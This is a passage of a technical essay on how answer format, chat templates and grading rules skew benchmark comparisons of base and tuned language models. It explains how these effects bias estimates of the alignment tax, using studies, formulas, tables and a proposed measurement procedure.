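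The chat template can lower a model's score even when the model writes nothing. In another of Verma's experiments, Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% on a sample of MMLU when it wrote its answers within the template. With letter scoring at the very start of the response, it scored only 21.1%, which is below chance, apparently because it wasn't about to write a letter at that point. The same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

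Tuning can therefore raise or lower the valid-answer rate, depending on whether the test requires the answer format the model learned. For example, suppose a base model and its tuned version would both get 80% of their valid answers right. On a test that uses the chat template and requires a boxed answer, 98% of the tuned model's responses and 60% of the base model's might be valid, so the tuned model would lead by 78.4% to 48%. On a test with solved examples that end in a fixed sentence, 50% of the tuned model's responses and 95% of the base model's might be valid, so the base model would lead by 76% to 40%.

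## How much of the tuned model's lead is format

One way to estimate how much of a tuned model's lead comes from format is to teach its base model the answer format and nothing else, then compare the two again. If B and T are the original scores of the base and tuned models, and B′ is the base model's score once it knows the format, then

format's share of the lead = (B′ − B) / (T − B)

Suppose the base model scores 40%, the tuned model scores 70%, and learning the format raises the base model's score to 62%. Format then accounts for 22 points of the tuned model's 30-point lead, or about 73%.

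The tuned model may also have something to learn about the test's format, so a fair estimate has to give both models the same lesson. If the lesson raises the tuned model from 70% to 74%, its lead is 12 points once both models know the format. Format then accounts for 18 of the original 30 points, or 60%.

It is hard to teach a model the answer format without teaching it anything else. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 100,000 practice questions, which may have taught some facts as well as the format. They also didn't compare each tuned model with its own base model.

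### Ten trainable vectors

The soft-prompt tuning that Erkan describes is a much smaller intervention. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it. Soft-prompt tuning adds ten vectors that don't correspond to any words in front of these, and trains only their values while the model itself stays frozen. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the ten vectors contain about 40,000 numbers, or 0.0006% of the total.

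Training runs for 80 steps on about 640 examples from the benchmark's own training set, which takes about a minute and a half for a model of that size. The tester then puts the trained vectors before every test question.

Erkan and four co-authors tried this on seven models and seven datasets. Format-following accuracy, the share of responses in the expected form, rose to 90–100%. It levelled off after about 40 steps on multiple-choice tests, where the model only had to copy an option with its letter, such as "A. Berlin". Tests with written answers took about 80 steps because the model had to learn a marker, a short phrase or LaTeX. Knowledge accuracy, which ignores the form of the answer, stayed flat.

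The team also tested base models with the question alone, with three solved examples, and with the soft prompt. The soft prompt left the smallest gap between base and tuned models. Erkan's summary doesn't give that gap for each model and test, so the gap can't be converted to a percentage. The soft prompts also helped some tuned models, which is a reason to use them for both base and tuned models.

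The near-zero scores of the base models under the other two methods also make the comparison hard to interpret. On most of the datasets, three solved examples were not enough to get exact matches. Yet in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the base version of Gemma-2-9B scored 76% on GSM8K with three examples. A likely reason is that an exact match fails whenever the model keeps writing after its answer, as Erkan's base model did with the seashells. A tester can often prevent this with a stop sequence, a piece of text that ends the response as soon as the model writes it. A stop sequence might therefore have closed some of the gap that soft prompts close.

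The team also used soft prompts to predict how base models will rank after tuning, so that a developer can choose between pretraining recipes without tuning every candidate. They counted how many swaps of neighbouring models would turn the predicted ranking into the tuned models' ranking. In one of Erkan's illustrations, a ranking based on near-zero scores was about 11 swaps away. A random order of seven models would need 10.5 swaps on average, so if the ranking included all seven, it was about as inaccurate as a random order. Soft-prompted scores predicted the ranking more reliably than the other two methods.

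This suggests that much of the difference between tuned models already exists before tuning. It doesn't show that tuning adds only format familiarity, because the ranking would stay the same if tuning also improved every model's reasoning by ten points.

### Could the vectors draw out more than format?

Ten vectors trained on 640 examples can't teach a frozen model much law or chemistry. They might still lead it to use a skill it already has but doesn't show by default. The score would then rise for a reason other than format.

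Soft prompts can do more than set the form of an answer. *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) reports that they match or nearly match ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as classification and summarization. Erkan's team kept the prompt short and the training brief to limit any effect beyond format.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) measures how far a model is from showing a behaviour on its own by counting the vectors needed to produce it. According to a post about the method, also titled *Soft prompts for evaluation*, one vector is enough to make even a small model repeat a single token, while partly eliciting chess or pathfinding could take many more. Printing "####" and stopping is probably closer to repeating a token, so ten vectors should be plenty.

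The soft-prompt vectors may also be enough to bring out better reasoning. A model that has read many worked solutions may need little prompting to write one, and writing out the steps would help it reach the right number. In Erkan's GSM8K example, the soft-prompted model shows its working in the special notation of the dataset's own solutions, so the vectors changed more than the last line of its answer.

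*Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes the same problem for ordinary fine-tuning. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 on the paper's test, mostly because the grader required a final line beginning "ANSWER:". Spot checks found responses that reasoned correctly but lacked this line. The paper divides the gain from tuning into three parts: learning to write the line, reasoning more reliably because the output has to be structured, and using the skill the training was meant to teach. A soft prompt could easily produce the first two together.

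Knowledge accuracy should rise if a soft prompt improves reasoning, but on tests with written answers it might not. The language model that judges the responses marks one correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so a base model that keeps writing gets several attempts. Suppose it solves 50% of the problems at the first attempt and reaches the right number later in another 8%. After training, it answers once, stops, and gets 58% right. Knowledge accuracy is 58% both times, although the model has become better at solving the problems. On multiple-choice tests, where the tester ranks the options by probability, unchanged knowledge accuracy is better evidence that only the format changed.

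A useful check would be to train the vectors on questions paired with answers that have the right form but belong to other questions. If the score rose as much as it does with the correct answers, the gain could hardly come from better reasoning. Kung and Peng used random guesses among the allowed labels for a similar purpose when they studied instruction tuning.

### Testing both models the same way

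A simpler approach is to give the base and tuned models the same prompt and measure the lead. Some developers' reports don't allow this comparison because the developers changed the scoring method between stages of training. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports an MMLU score of 44.6% for the tuned model Steerling-8B, based on the answers it wrote. For earlier stages, the developers often used estimates of the probability the model assigned to each answer.

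The table collects the earlier MMLU and MMLU-Pro results for pairs of base and tuned models. Only the first four of its six rows use the same labels and scoring for both models in a pair.

| Models | Test | Tested alike? | Tuned model's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | MMLU, letters | Yes | −0.3 |
| Qwen 14B | MMLU-Pro, letters | Yes | +13.9 |
| Qwen 14B | MMLU-Pro, numbers | Yes | +1.0 |
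| Mistral 7B | MMLU-Pro, numbers | Yes | −0.1 |
| Previous Olmo generation, 32B | MMLU | No | About +1 |
| Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think | MMLU | No | About +9 |

Only one of the four leads measured under equal conditions is large, and it nearly disappears when the labels change from letters to numbers. But equal conditions aren't always fair, because a prompt can suit one model much better than the other. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave the base version of Qwen3-1.7B prompts in chat format, and the model produced gibberish because it had not learned the format's special markers.

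A plain prompt can put the tuned model at a disadvantage instead. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used the same prompt format for base and tuned models, and the 32-billion-parameter tuned model did worse than its base. Switching a tuned model from its chat format to the shared one changed its answers about as much as replacing it with a neighbouring model.

Solved examples help a base model without requiring a chat template. On GSM8K, three examples raised the Gemma-2-9B base model's score from 50% to 76%, while the tuned version scored 86.5%. The examples therefore account for 26 of the 36.5 points between them, or 71%. The base model answered only 50 problems, so the true share could be well under half or close to 100%. Examples also show a model how to reason, so not all of the 71% comes from format.

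The effect of examples depends on the model. Bunn and colleagues' small OLMo model stayed at chance with or without them. In Munjal and colleagues' tests, most base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K without examples, so those tuned versions had no lead for format to explain. However, the team sampled base and tuned models differently.

At the other extreme, *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) found that tuned models led base models by 37.8 points on questions about literature and language when people marked the answers, and by 26.6 points when the language model Sol did. A human marker doesn't need a boxed answer or a letter, so failures to extract an answer can't explain the lead. The base models did badly because they rarely wrote the linguistic analysis that the questions asked for. They may have been unable to, or may not have treated the questions as requests for analysis. The tuned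 and base models also had different prompts and different limits on answer length.

### Lists of facts

*ListQA* is the main evidence that tuning can add a lot even after a base model has learned the format from examples. Each of its 9,045 questions asks for three to ten facts, such as which college teams went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. Simple questions require a flat list, while others require details under each item, such as a team's record, so the model has to choose the right kind of list as well as the right facts.

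The researchers gave only the base models solved examples, five per prompt, because a base model without any could fail just by misunderstanding the format. The base models therefore already had some help with the format in this comparison.

The content score is F1, which is high only if the model lists most of the correct items and few wrong ones. The next table also shows the share of responses with a perfectly formatted list and the share with no list.

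| Model | F1: base | F1: tuned | Perfect format: base | Perfect format: tuned | No list: base | No list: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1% | 16.0% | 43.6% | 53.9% | 13.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.9% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 8.6% | 13.4% | 42.5% | 49.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% |

*ListQA* calls the further improvement in format marginal, and its main measure of format hardly changed for Qwen 3.5 35B. But the share of perfectly formatted lists rose by 7 to 18 points. Format can affect F1 directly, because a program has to extract the items before the judge can mark them.

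Format accounts for roughly 18% of the tuned Gemma model's 6.9-point lead in F1. This estimate assumes that only responses with no list lose marks for format, and that they would otherwise have scored as well as the rest. Under those assumptions, the base model's F1 would have been about 10.4% instead of 9.1% if it had failed to write a list as rarely as the tuned version. The same calculation attributes 10% of the lead to format for Qwen 3.5 35B and none for Qwen 3.5 9B.

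Under the much harsher assumption that F1 rises in proportion to the share of perfectly formatted lists, format would account for 31% of the lead for both Gemma and Qwen 3.5 35B, and 68% for Qwen 3.5 9B. These figures are probably too high. When Qwen 3.5 35B's tuned version reasoned before answering, its score on the main format measure rose from 51.7% to 90.1%. A proportional rise would have taken F1 from 13.4% to about 23%, but it reached only 18.2%, even though reasoning probably also helped the model find more facts.

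So most of the lead that remained after five examples probably came from better content, at least for the two larger models. This doesn't mean that tuning added facts, since a tuned model may just be better at recalling what it already knows when it has to produce several items at once. *ListQA* has a measure of recall that ignores format, which would have made the comparison clearer, but for the base models it reports only F1 and the format measures.

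### Step-by-step instructions

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers. They extracted 351,000 practical procedures from web pages on 14 topics and set aside 7,000 of them as a test called How2Bench. A model gets a goal, a list of resources and the required number of steps, and has to write the procedure. A grading model then fails the response if it finds any error that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. In one example, a procedure for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment fails, however neatly its steps are numbered, because it leaves out the 30 days in which the co-owners may buy the share.

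The base and tuned models got the same three solved examples, in prompts that differed only slightly in wording. The team also counted how often each model wrote the wrong number of steps.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Lead | Wrong number of steps: base | Wrong number of steps: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 6.4% | 6.0% | −0.4 | 10.4% | 37.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.3% | 27.4% | +5.1 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
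| OLMo 2 32B | 35.5% | 40.6% | +5.1 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.9% | 30.2% | +5.3 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Format errors of this kind can't explain much of Olmo 3 7B's lead. If all the base model's responses with the wrong number of steps had been correct, its score would have risen by only two points. If they had been correct as often as the tuned model's responses are, it would have risen by about 0.6 points. Olmo 3 7B's lead is larger, at 8.3 points, in a second set of scores in the paper, so format errors would explain an even smaller share of it.

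The team also fine-tuned models on 100,000 other procedures in the test's format. This raised the score of Olmo 3 7B's base model by 1.2 points, or 23% of the tuned model's lead. The model may also have learned some content from these procedures, so format probably accounts for less than 23% of the lead.

The same training lowered the tuned model's score from 30.2% to 22.1%, four points behind the fine-tuned base model. The training seems to have damaged the tuned model's way of answering as well as teaching it the format. Its responses shrank from 102 tokens to 74 on average, while the base model's shrank only from 97 to 88, and the grader tends to favour longer responses. The scores after equal training are therefore not enough to conclude that the tuned model never had a real advantage.

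Chang and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, with the grader's verdict as the main reward, which raised the scores of three tuned models by 10 to 13 points. Length was an important part of the format. Qwen3-8B scored 48.6% when the training also rewarded responses of about the same length as the original procedures. Without this length reward, its responses were about 50% longer than the originals and it scored 67.0%. A model's score can therefore depend on the style of its answers even when a language model does the marking.

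To find out whether format also explained the gains that remained under length control, the team applied the same training to Olmo 3 7B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points to every checkpoint. The further gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points for the checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining to 20.3 points for the final one. The team argues that a weak model should be able to learn a format about as well as a strong one, so a gain from learning the format would not have grown this way.

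That argument doesn't work on its own, because better formatting raises a model's score more when the model knows more. Suppose training raises the valid-answer rate from 50% to 100% and changes nothing else. A model that gets 10% of its valid answers right gains 5 points, while one that gets 40% right gains 20. But only 3.4% of the final copy's responses had the wrong number of steps before the extra training. Correcting those could not have added 20 points, so the conclusion still seems right.

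As another check, the team limited reinforcement learning to some of the 14 topics, because practice with a format should help equally on all of them. They conclude that format can't account for the gains. But a general habit, such as always stating times and quantities, would also carry over to other topics, so this check separates format from skill less well than the error counts do.

These gains came from extra training on this kind of task. The same training changed scores on 12 other benchmarks by about one point or less on average, so the result does little to explain why ordinary tuning raises MMLU scores. But it does show that a large gain after pretraining can come mostly from something other than format.

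### Why the share varies

The score depends on the product of knowledge and format, so there is no unique way to divide a gain between them. In the earlier formula, S = kb + (1 − kb)/4, k is knowledge and b is symbol binding. If tuning raises k from 0.50 to 0.70 and b from 0.40 to 0.90, the score rises from 40% to about 72%.

Teaching the base model the format first would raise b and add 18.75 points, or 58% of the gain. Teaching it the knowledge first would add 6 points, and the format would then add 26.25, or 81%. Both calculations are correct. Soft-prompt tuning of the base model measures format's share in the first way, so it would give a lower share than removing the format from the tuned model.

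The formula also explains why the share should be small when a base model has learned the format in pretraining. Perfect symbol binding could add only

0.75 × k × (1 − b)

to its score. With k = 0.70, that is 31.5 points if b is 0.40 but only 2.6 points if b is 0.95.

Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model averaged about 77% on MMLU. Its midtraining data included instructions and multiple-choice questions. Nobody has measured b for this model. If it is 0.95, k must be about 0.73, and perfect binding would raise the score by 2.7 points. That is about 30% of the Think model's nine-point lead, and a lower b would make the share larger.

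The final table lists the estimates for pairs of models, roughly from older to newer. The first two rows use scores from Robinson and colleagues, and the fourth uses scores from *The Atomic Instruction Gap*. "Up to" marks estimates that probably include something besides format, such as the ability to compare the options.

| Models | Test and prompt | Tuned model's lead | Share due to format | Basis of the estimate |
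|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | OpenBookQA, letters, 5 examples | 36.0 | Up to 97% | Lead under cloze scoring |
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | RACE-m, letters, 5 examples | 39.4 | Up to 76% | Lead under cloze scoring |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K, no examples | 36.5 | Up to 71% | Three examples for the base model |
| Qwen 14B | MMLU-Pro, letters, no examples | 13.9 | Up to 93% | Lead with number labels |
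| Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think | MMLU, different settings | About 9 | About 30% | Assumes b = 0.95 |
| Olmo 3 7B | How2Bench, 3 examples | 5.3 | Up to 23% | Fine-tuning the base model (Chang and colleagues) |
| Gemma 4 31B | *ListQA*, 5 examples for the base model only | 6.9 | 18–31% | Rates of format errors |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | *ListQA*, 5 examples for the base model only | 3.4 | 0–68% | Rates of format errors |
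| Qwen 3.5 35B | *ListQA*, 5 examples for the base model only | 4.8 | 10–31% | Rates of format errors |

The table leaves out pairs in which the base model matched or beat the tuned model, such as Falcon-40B on MMLU, because format's share of the lead is undefined when the lead is zero and meaningless when it is negative. When the lead is small, as with Qwen 3.5 9B, a two-point error in the model's score would change the share greatly.

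The estimated share of the lead due to format is mostly lower for newer models, which would be expected if pretraining now teaches more of the format. But the newer models were also tested on different benchmarks, and in most of those rows the base model's prompt included solved examples. Qwen 14B, whose prompt had no solved examples, has one of the highest shares. Measuring how much the change in pretraining matters would require testing old and new pairs of base and tuned models on the same benchmark with the same prompts, and teaching the format to all of them.

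## How format learning distorts estimates of the alignment tax

The difference between a model's benchmark scores before and after tuning reflects changes in both capability and format competence. An estimate of the alignment tax based on that difference can therefore be too small or too large, or even have the wrong sign.

### Two invented examples

In the first example, tuning damages a model's knowledge but improves its symbol binding. The tester uses letter scoring, so the score is S = kb + (1 − kb)/4, where k is knowledge and b is symbol binding. The numbers in this example and the second are illustrative.

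| | k | b | kb | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 61.0% |
| After tuning | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 65.4% |

The tester would report that tuning added 4.4 points, although the model can answer five fewer questions in every hundred. Better binding could have hidden a larger loss, since the score would not have dropped until k fell below 0.49. If the base model had already found the right letter 98% of the time, it would have scored 69.1%, and the tester would have seen a drop of 3.7 points.

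In the second example, the models write out their answers and a program marks them. The score is then the valid-answer rate times the accuracy among valid answers.

| | Valid-answer rate | Accuracy among valid answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| After tuning | 80% | 65% | 52% |

Now the tester would report a tax of five points, but if the unreadable responses are right as often as the readable ones, the model has gained five points.

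That assumption is wrong if the readable answers were mostly to easy questions. Without it, the tester knows only that the base model solved between 57% and 62% of the questions and the tuned model between 52% and 72%. The true change could be anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 15-point gain. The tester can narrow that range only by examining the unreadable responses.

### InstructGPT's losses on reading tests

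The alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues found in InstructGPT varied greatly between tests. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' scores with no solved examples in the prompt, on HellaSwag and on DROP, which asks for a short written answer about a passage.

| Model | DROP (F1) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.5 | 78.1% |
| After supervised tuning | 15.8 | 75.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 13.1 | 74.3% |
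| After reinforcement learning mixed with pretraining text | 15.2 | 80.7% |

For HellaSwag, the team compared the probabilities of the option texts, so the models didn't have to write anything. For DROP, the models wrote an answer, and the team cut it off at the first line break. A program then calculated F1, which here measures the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer.

In one DROP question, a passage gives the shares of a city's population in several age groups and the model has to name the second largest. The reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its 12 words match the reference. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.40 instead of 1.

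The tuning data probably encouraged answers in full sentences, because about 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customer use. Supervised tuning caused about 12 of the 14 points lost on DROP, which would make sense if much of the loss came from a change in style.

Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning turned the HellaSwag loss into a gain, but left the DROP score 12 points below GPT-3's. This is also consistent with a change in answer style, since of the two, only DROP depends on how the model words its answer. But HellaSwag resembles pretraining more closely than DROP does, so the extra text may have helped more on HellaSwag for that reason. In a further experiment, the right weight on the pretraining text removed the losses on both DROP and SQuAD, another reading test. The text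 may have restored either reading ability or the habit of answering briefly.

SQuAD's prompt tells the model to respond "Not in background" when a passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that writes "The passage doesn't say" loses credit for a correct judgement. The reading tests therefore probably exaggerated InstructGPT's alignment tax, but average scores can't show by how much.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* follows Ouyang and colleagues in using F1 for SQuAD and DROP. It scores translations by BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Tuning that makes a model wordier could lower all three scores.

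*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) found the opposite on DROP, where scores rose with every preference-training method tested. Scores also rose with most methods on OpenBookQA and TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. But MMLU scores fell slightly in models tuned from a base model, particularly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

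The paper attributes the gains on OpenBookQA and TriviaQA to better instruction following. If the same improvement also helped on MMLU, the small drop there understates the loss of knowledge. The results on DROP may differ from InstructGPT's partly because these comparisons start from models that had already been through supervised tuning, the stage at which InstructGPT lost most of its points.

### Sparrow and GPT-4

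Some early comparisons gave the untuned model more help. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue model that DeepMind made from Chinchilla. Standard test prompts would have looked very different from Sparrow's training data, so the team rewrote each question and answer as turns in a conversation.

They then compared Sparrow with an untuned Chinchilla prompted to act as a dialogue assistant. This baseline is fairer than plain Chinchilla because both models had help with the conversational format. With plain Chinchilla as the baseline, the measured effect of tuning would have included anything the dialogue prompt could do on its own. Compared with the prompted model, Sparrow showed a negligible tax on MMLU when the prompts contained solved examples.

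OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also found almost no tax. Across the multiple-choice parts of many exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF 74.0%. The exam prompts contained solved questions with explanations. The model then wrote its own explanation, and OpenAI took the answer letter from it or had the model choose a letter afterwards.

These prompts suit a base model well. One begins like an answer key, with the line "Here are the answers for the problems in the exam", so a base model only has to continue the document. If the setup favoured either model, it was probably the base model, which would make any alignment tax look larger. The near-zero difference is therefore fairly good evidence against a large average drop in performance.

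Better binding could still hide a small loss in k. If all the exams had four options, the two scores would correspond to kb values of about 0.649 and 0.653. If tuning also raised b from 0.95 to 0.98, k would have fallen from about 0.68 to 0.67. But the solved examples probably made b high even before tuning, which leaves little room for better binding to hide a loss.

The average also hides large changes on individual exams. OpenAI ran each final exam once, with some randomness in the explanations, so chance may account for part of these changes. OpenAI acknowledges that a comparison on free-response questions would not be fair. Its prompts for those questions were mostly plain requests, which favour a model tuned to follow instructions.

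### A gain too large to be ability

Using the same settings for both models doesn't always remove the problem. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) tested a multilingual model after supervised tuning and again after 40 steps of reinforcement learning, with the same testing program and text-generation method.

| Test | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning | Change, in points |
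|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.7% | 84.8% | +36.1 |
| GSM8K | 85.8% | 94.3% | +8.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.9% | 74.4% | +1.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 72.1% | 74.6% | +2.5 |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and its problems are mostly much harder than those in MATH. A model that solves 73% of AIME problems should have little trouble with most of MATH, so the first MATH score of 48.7% probably doesn't reflect the model's ability. More likely, the grader missed many correct answers, and reinforcement learning taught the model to write them in a format the grader could parse.

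Other results in the same evaluation fit this explanation. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, the score rose from 67.7% to 83.7%. Exact matches on an English reading test rose by almost 17 points.

If reinforcement learning had lowered this model's mathematical ability by five points, its MATH score would still have risen by about 30 points. AIME is a better guide here, and the AIME scores show no sign of a loss. But the AIME gains are small and each year's competition has only 30 problems, so the gains are weak evidence of improvement.

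### Different prompts in *The Alignment Paradox*

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much larger tax on factual knowledge. They tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions cover people, places and works, many of them obscure. In the main results, tuning lowered accuracy in every pair, by 7.6 to 10.7 points. Their main concern is that tuning made confident errors 10 to 35 times as common. They define these as wrong answers to which a model gives an average token probability of at least 95%.

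The base models got an instruction to give only the name of the entity, followed by two solved examples, which asked who wrote *1984* and what the capital of France is. The tuned models got the same instruction in their chat template, without examples. The examples could have favoured the base models by showing exactly what kind of answer to give.

The grader removed phrases such as "Sure, the answer is" and accepted any recognised name for the correct entity, so wording probably doesn't explain a ten-point drop. Response length might matter more. In a test of one DPO-tuned model, about half the responses reached the 32-token limit, which could have cut some off before the answer. The team found that doubling the limit hardly changed the rate of confident errors, but accuracy could still have changed.

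More seriously, the paper's figures are inconsistent about the direction of the change. An appendix gives accuracy for each dataset. The last two columns combine those figures, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Model | Main results: base | Main results: tuned | Appendix: base | Appendix: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 41% | 51% |
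| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 47% | 57% |

Tuning lowers these models' scores by 8 to 11 points in the main results but raises them by 10 to 12 in the appendix. The appendix labels its measure exact match, while the main text describes matching any recognised name, so different scoring may partly explain the discrepancy. Until it is explained, neither set of figures is good evidence about whether tuning reduced accuracy. Khalil and Mourad's result is better evidence of such a loss, since it held when both models had the same prompt.

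The increase in confident errors is more reliable. It appears in both sets of figures, and two people who read 500 of the errors judged 98.6% of them to be real mistakes. Huang and colleagues also gave some tuned models a bare question to find out whether the chat template was responsible.

| Model | Base, two examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
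| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that most of the increase comes from changes to the models' weights. But switching to a bare question removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so tuning does seem to have an effect, though a smaller one than the main results suggest. The main text also describes the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but the version in the appendix lacks the instruction and the two examples. A matched comparison would keep both and report accuracy as well as confident errors.

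### Broken format and wrong content

A more careful way to grade is to record why each answer failed. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) did this for Qwen3.5-4B. Yuan started from a version that had already had supervised tuning, trained it on 549 pairs of preferred and rejected responses with a form of DPO, and repeated the training eight times with different random seeds.

The model had three tasks about company filings, with 160 questions each. In extraction, it had to find a company's stock symbol, a section and a date, and write them in JSON. In the tool task, it had to write a command for a search tool. In routing, it had to give a query one of five labels, such as "COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE".

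Yuan's grader first checks whether an answer has the required form. If it does but isn't an exact match, the grader checks whether it differs from the correct answer only in wording. If so, the answer still counts toward accuracy. If not, the grader counts it as a content error.

This mattered most for extraction. Partway through training, the model often wrote "1" instead of "Item 1", or the reverse. Its average score was 61.6% with exact matching but 98.8% when the grader treated the two as equivalent. A tester who used only exact matching would have reported a large drop in a skill the model still had. Yuan found the problem in a pilot study and fixed the rule for section names before the main study.

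The final results differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Before preference training | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 |
| Tool command | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 |

Yuan decided in advance to treat a change as negligible only if the confidence intervals lay within five points of zero. Of the three tasks, only extraction met this standard. Meeting it is better evidence that there is no tax than the usual lack of a significant difference, which can just mean that the study was too small to detect one.

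For routing, the grader's categories show how the failures changed during training. The last column is the accuracy among valid answers, calculated from the averages.

| Training steps | Correct | Broken format | Wrong content | Correct among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 85% |
| 24–30 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% | 82% |
| 84–98 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% | 73% |
| 112–138 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% | 72% |
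| 180 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% | 71% |

Over the last three rows, the score rises by about five points entirely because the model gives fewer invalid answers. Accuracy among valid answers falls slightly, so the apparent recovery reflects better formatting rather than better content.

Format failures account for at most about a third of the 30-point drop on routing, since 10.6% of the answers had a broken format at the end. The true share may be smaller, because the broken answers were mostly invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Inventing a sixth category is arguably a failure to understand the task, and a more tolerant grader shouldn't give credit for it.

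Most of the preference pairs favoured long, detailed responses, which may be why the task that required a single label suffered most. Yuan doesn't claim to have shown this, since the study had only three tasks and one small model. The training changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters, so ordinary preference training could have quite different effects.

### Predicting what people do

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) report a loss that seems to have little to do with the prompt format. They compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models at predicting 10,050 decisions people made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over how to divide a sum of money. For each decision, they gave the model the rules, the game so far and the start of a JSON answer, then read the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept"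 and "reject". They measured how closely these probabilities correlated with the people's actual decisions.

When each model got the prompt format that suited it (plain text for base models, the chat template for tuned ones), the base model won 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both models got the same plain prompt, and to 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat template. The difference in format therefore accounted for only part of the base models' lead, since they won even with the chat template, which they had never been trained to use.

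The method also avoids problems with written answers. The prompt stops where the decision should go, there are no letters to link to options, and the model can't lower its score by continuing to write. For each game, Shapira and colleagues excluded model pairs if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words or if both predicted poorly. These filters removed about half of the comparisons. The result therefore applies to models that can already use the format and provides little evidence about those that can't. Several base models needed the JSON opening, and with looser prompts their probability on the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

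Tuned models were better at predicting other kinds of decisions, winning 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also predicted the first round of the longer bargaining games better, winning 61 comparisons to 32, but fell behind once the players had a history with each other. A general difficulty with the answer format would have hurt tuned models in all these settings. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes predictions towards how people ought to behave, which works well for simple choices but poorly once players retaliate or build a reputation.

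Their review of earlier work on the alignment tax also cites Munjal and colleagues' comparison, which is weaker evidence of a tax than their own because it sampled the two kinds of model differently.

### How to measure the tax more fairly

A fairer estimate needs several scores for each model. The following procedure would deal with most of the problems in these studies.

1. Give every model the same questions, solved examples and length limit. Test each one with both a plain prompt and the chat template, since either format alone may favour one model.

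2. Ask for the answers in several forms, such as letters, numbers and the text of the chosen option. Lost knowledge should lower the score in all of them, while a problem with one format should not.

3. Report the valid-answer rate separately, and have a person or a second grader check the responses that the first grader couldn't read. *The Format Tax* (2026), which measures how much worse models reason when they have to produce structured output, shows why this matters. Its program missed correct answers on MATH500 because they were embedded in unfamiliar markup, and the measured loss became smaller when a language model judged the answers instead.

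4. Teach the answer format to both models, for example by soft-prompt tuning, and test them again. In the first invented example, this would reveal the hidden loss.

5. Report the results after each stage of training. InstructGPT's loss on DROP came mostly from supervised tuning, so a comparison of only the first and last models could wrongly blame reinforcement learning. Testing during a stage can also help, as it did for Yuan.

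6. Decide beforehand how small a change counts as no tax, and repeat the training with different random seeds where possible. In Yuan's eight runs, the loss on routing ranged from 17 to 45 points.

Few outsiders could carry out the whole procedure, because most developers don't release a model from every stage, and repeating a large model's training would cost too much. The first three steps require no training, and they would have been enough to expose the MATH problem in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*.

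### Should the estimate leave out format?

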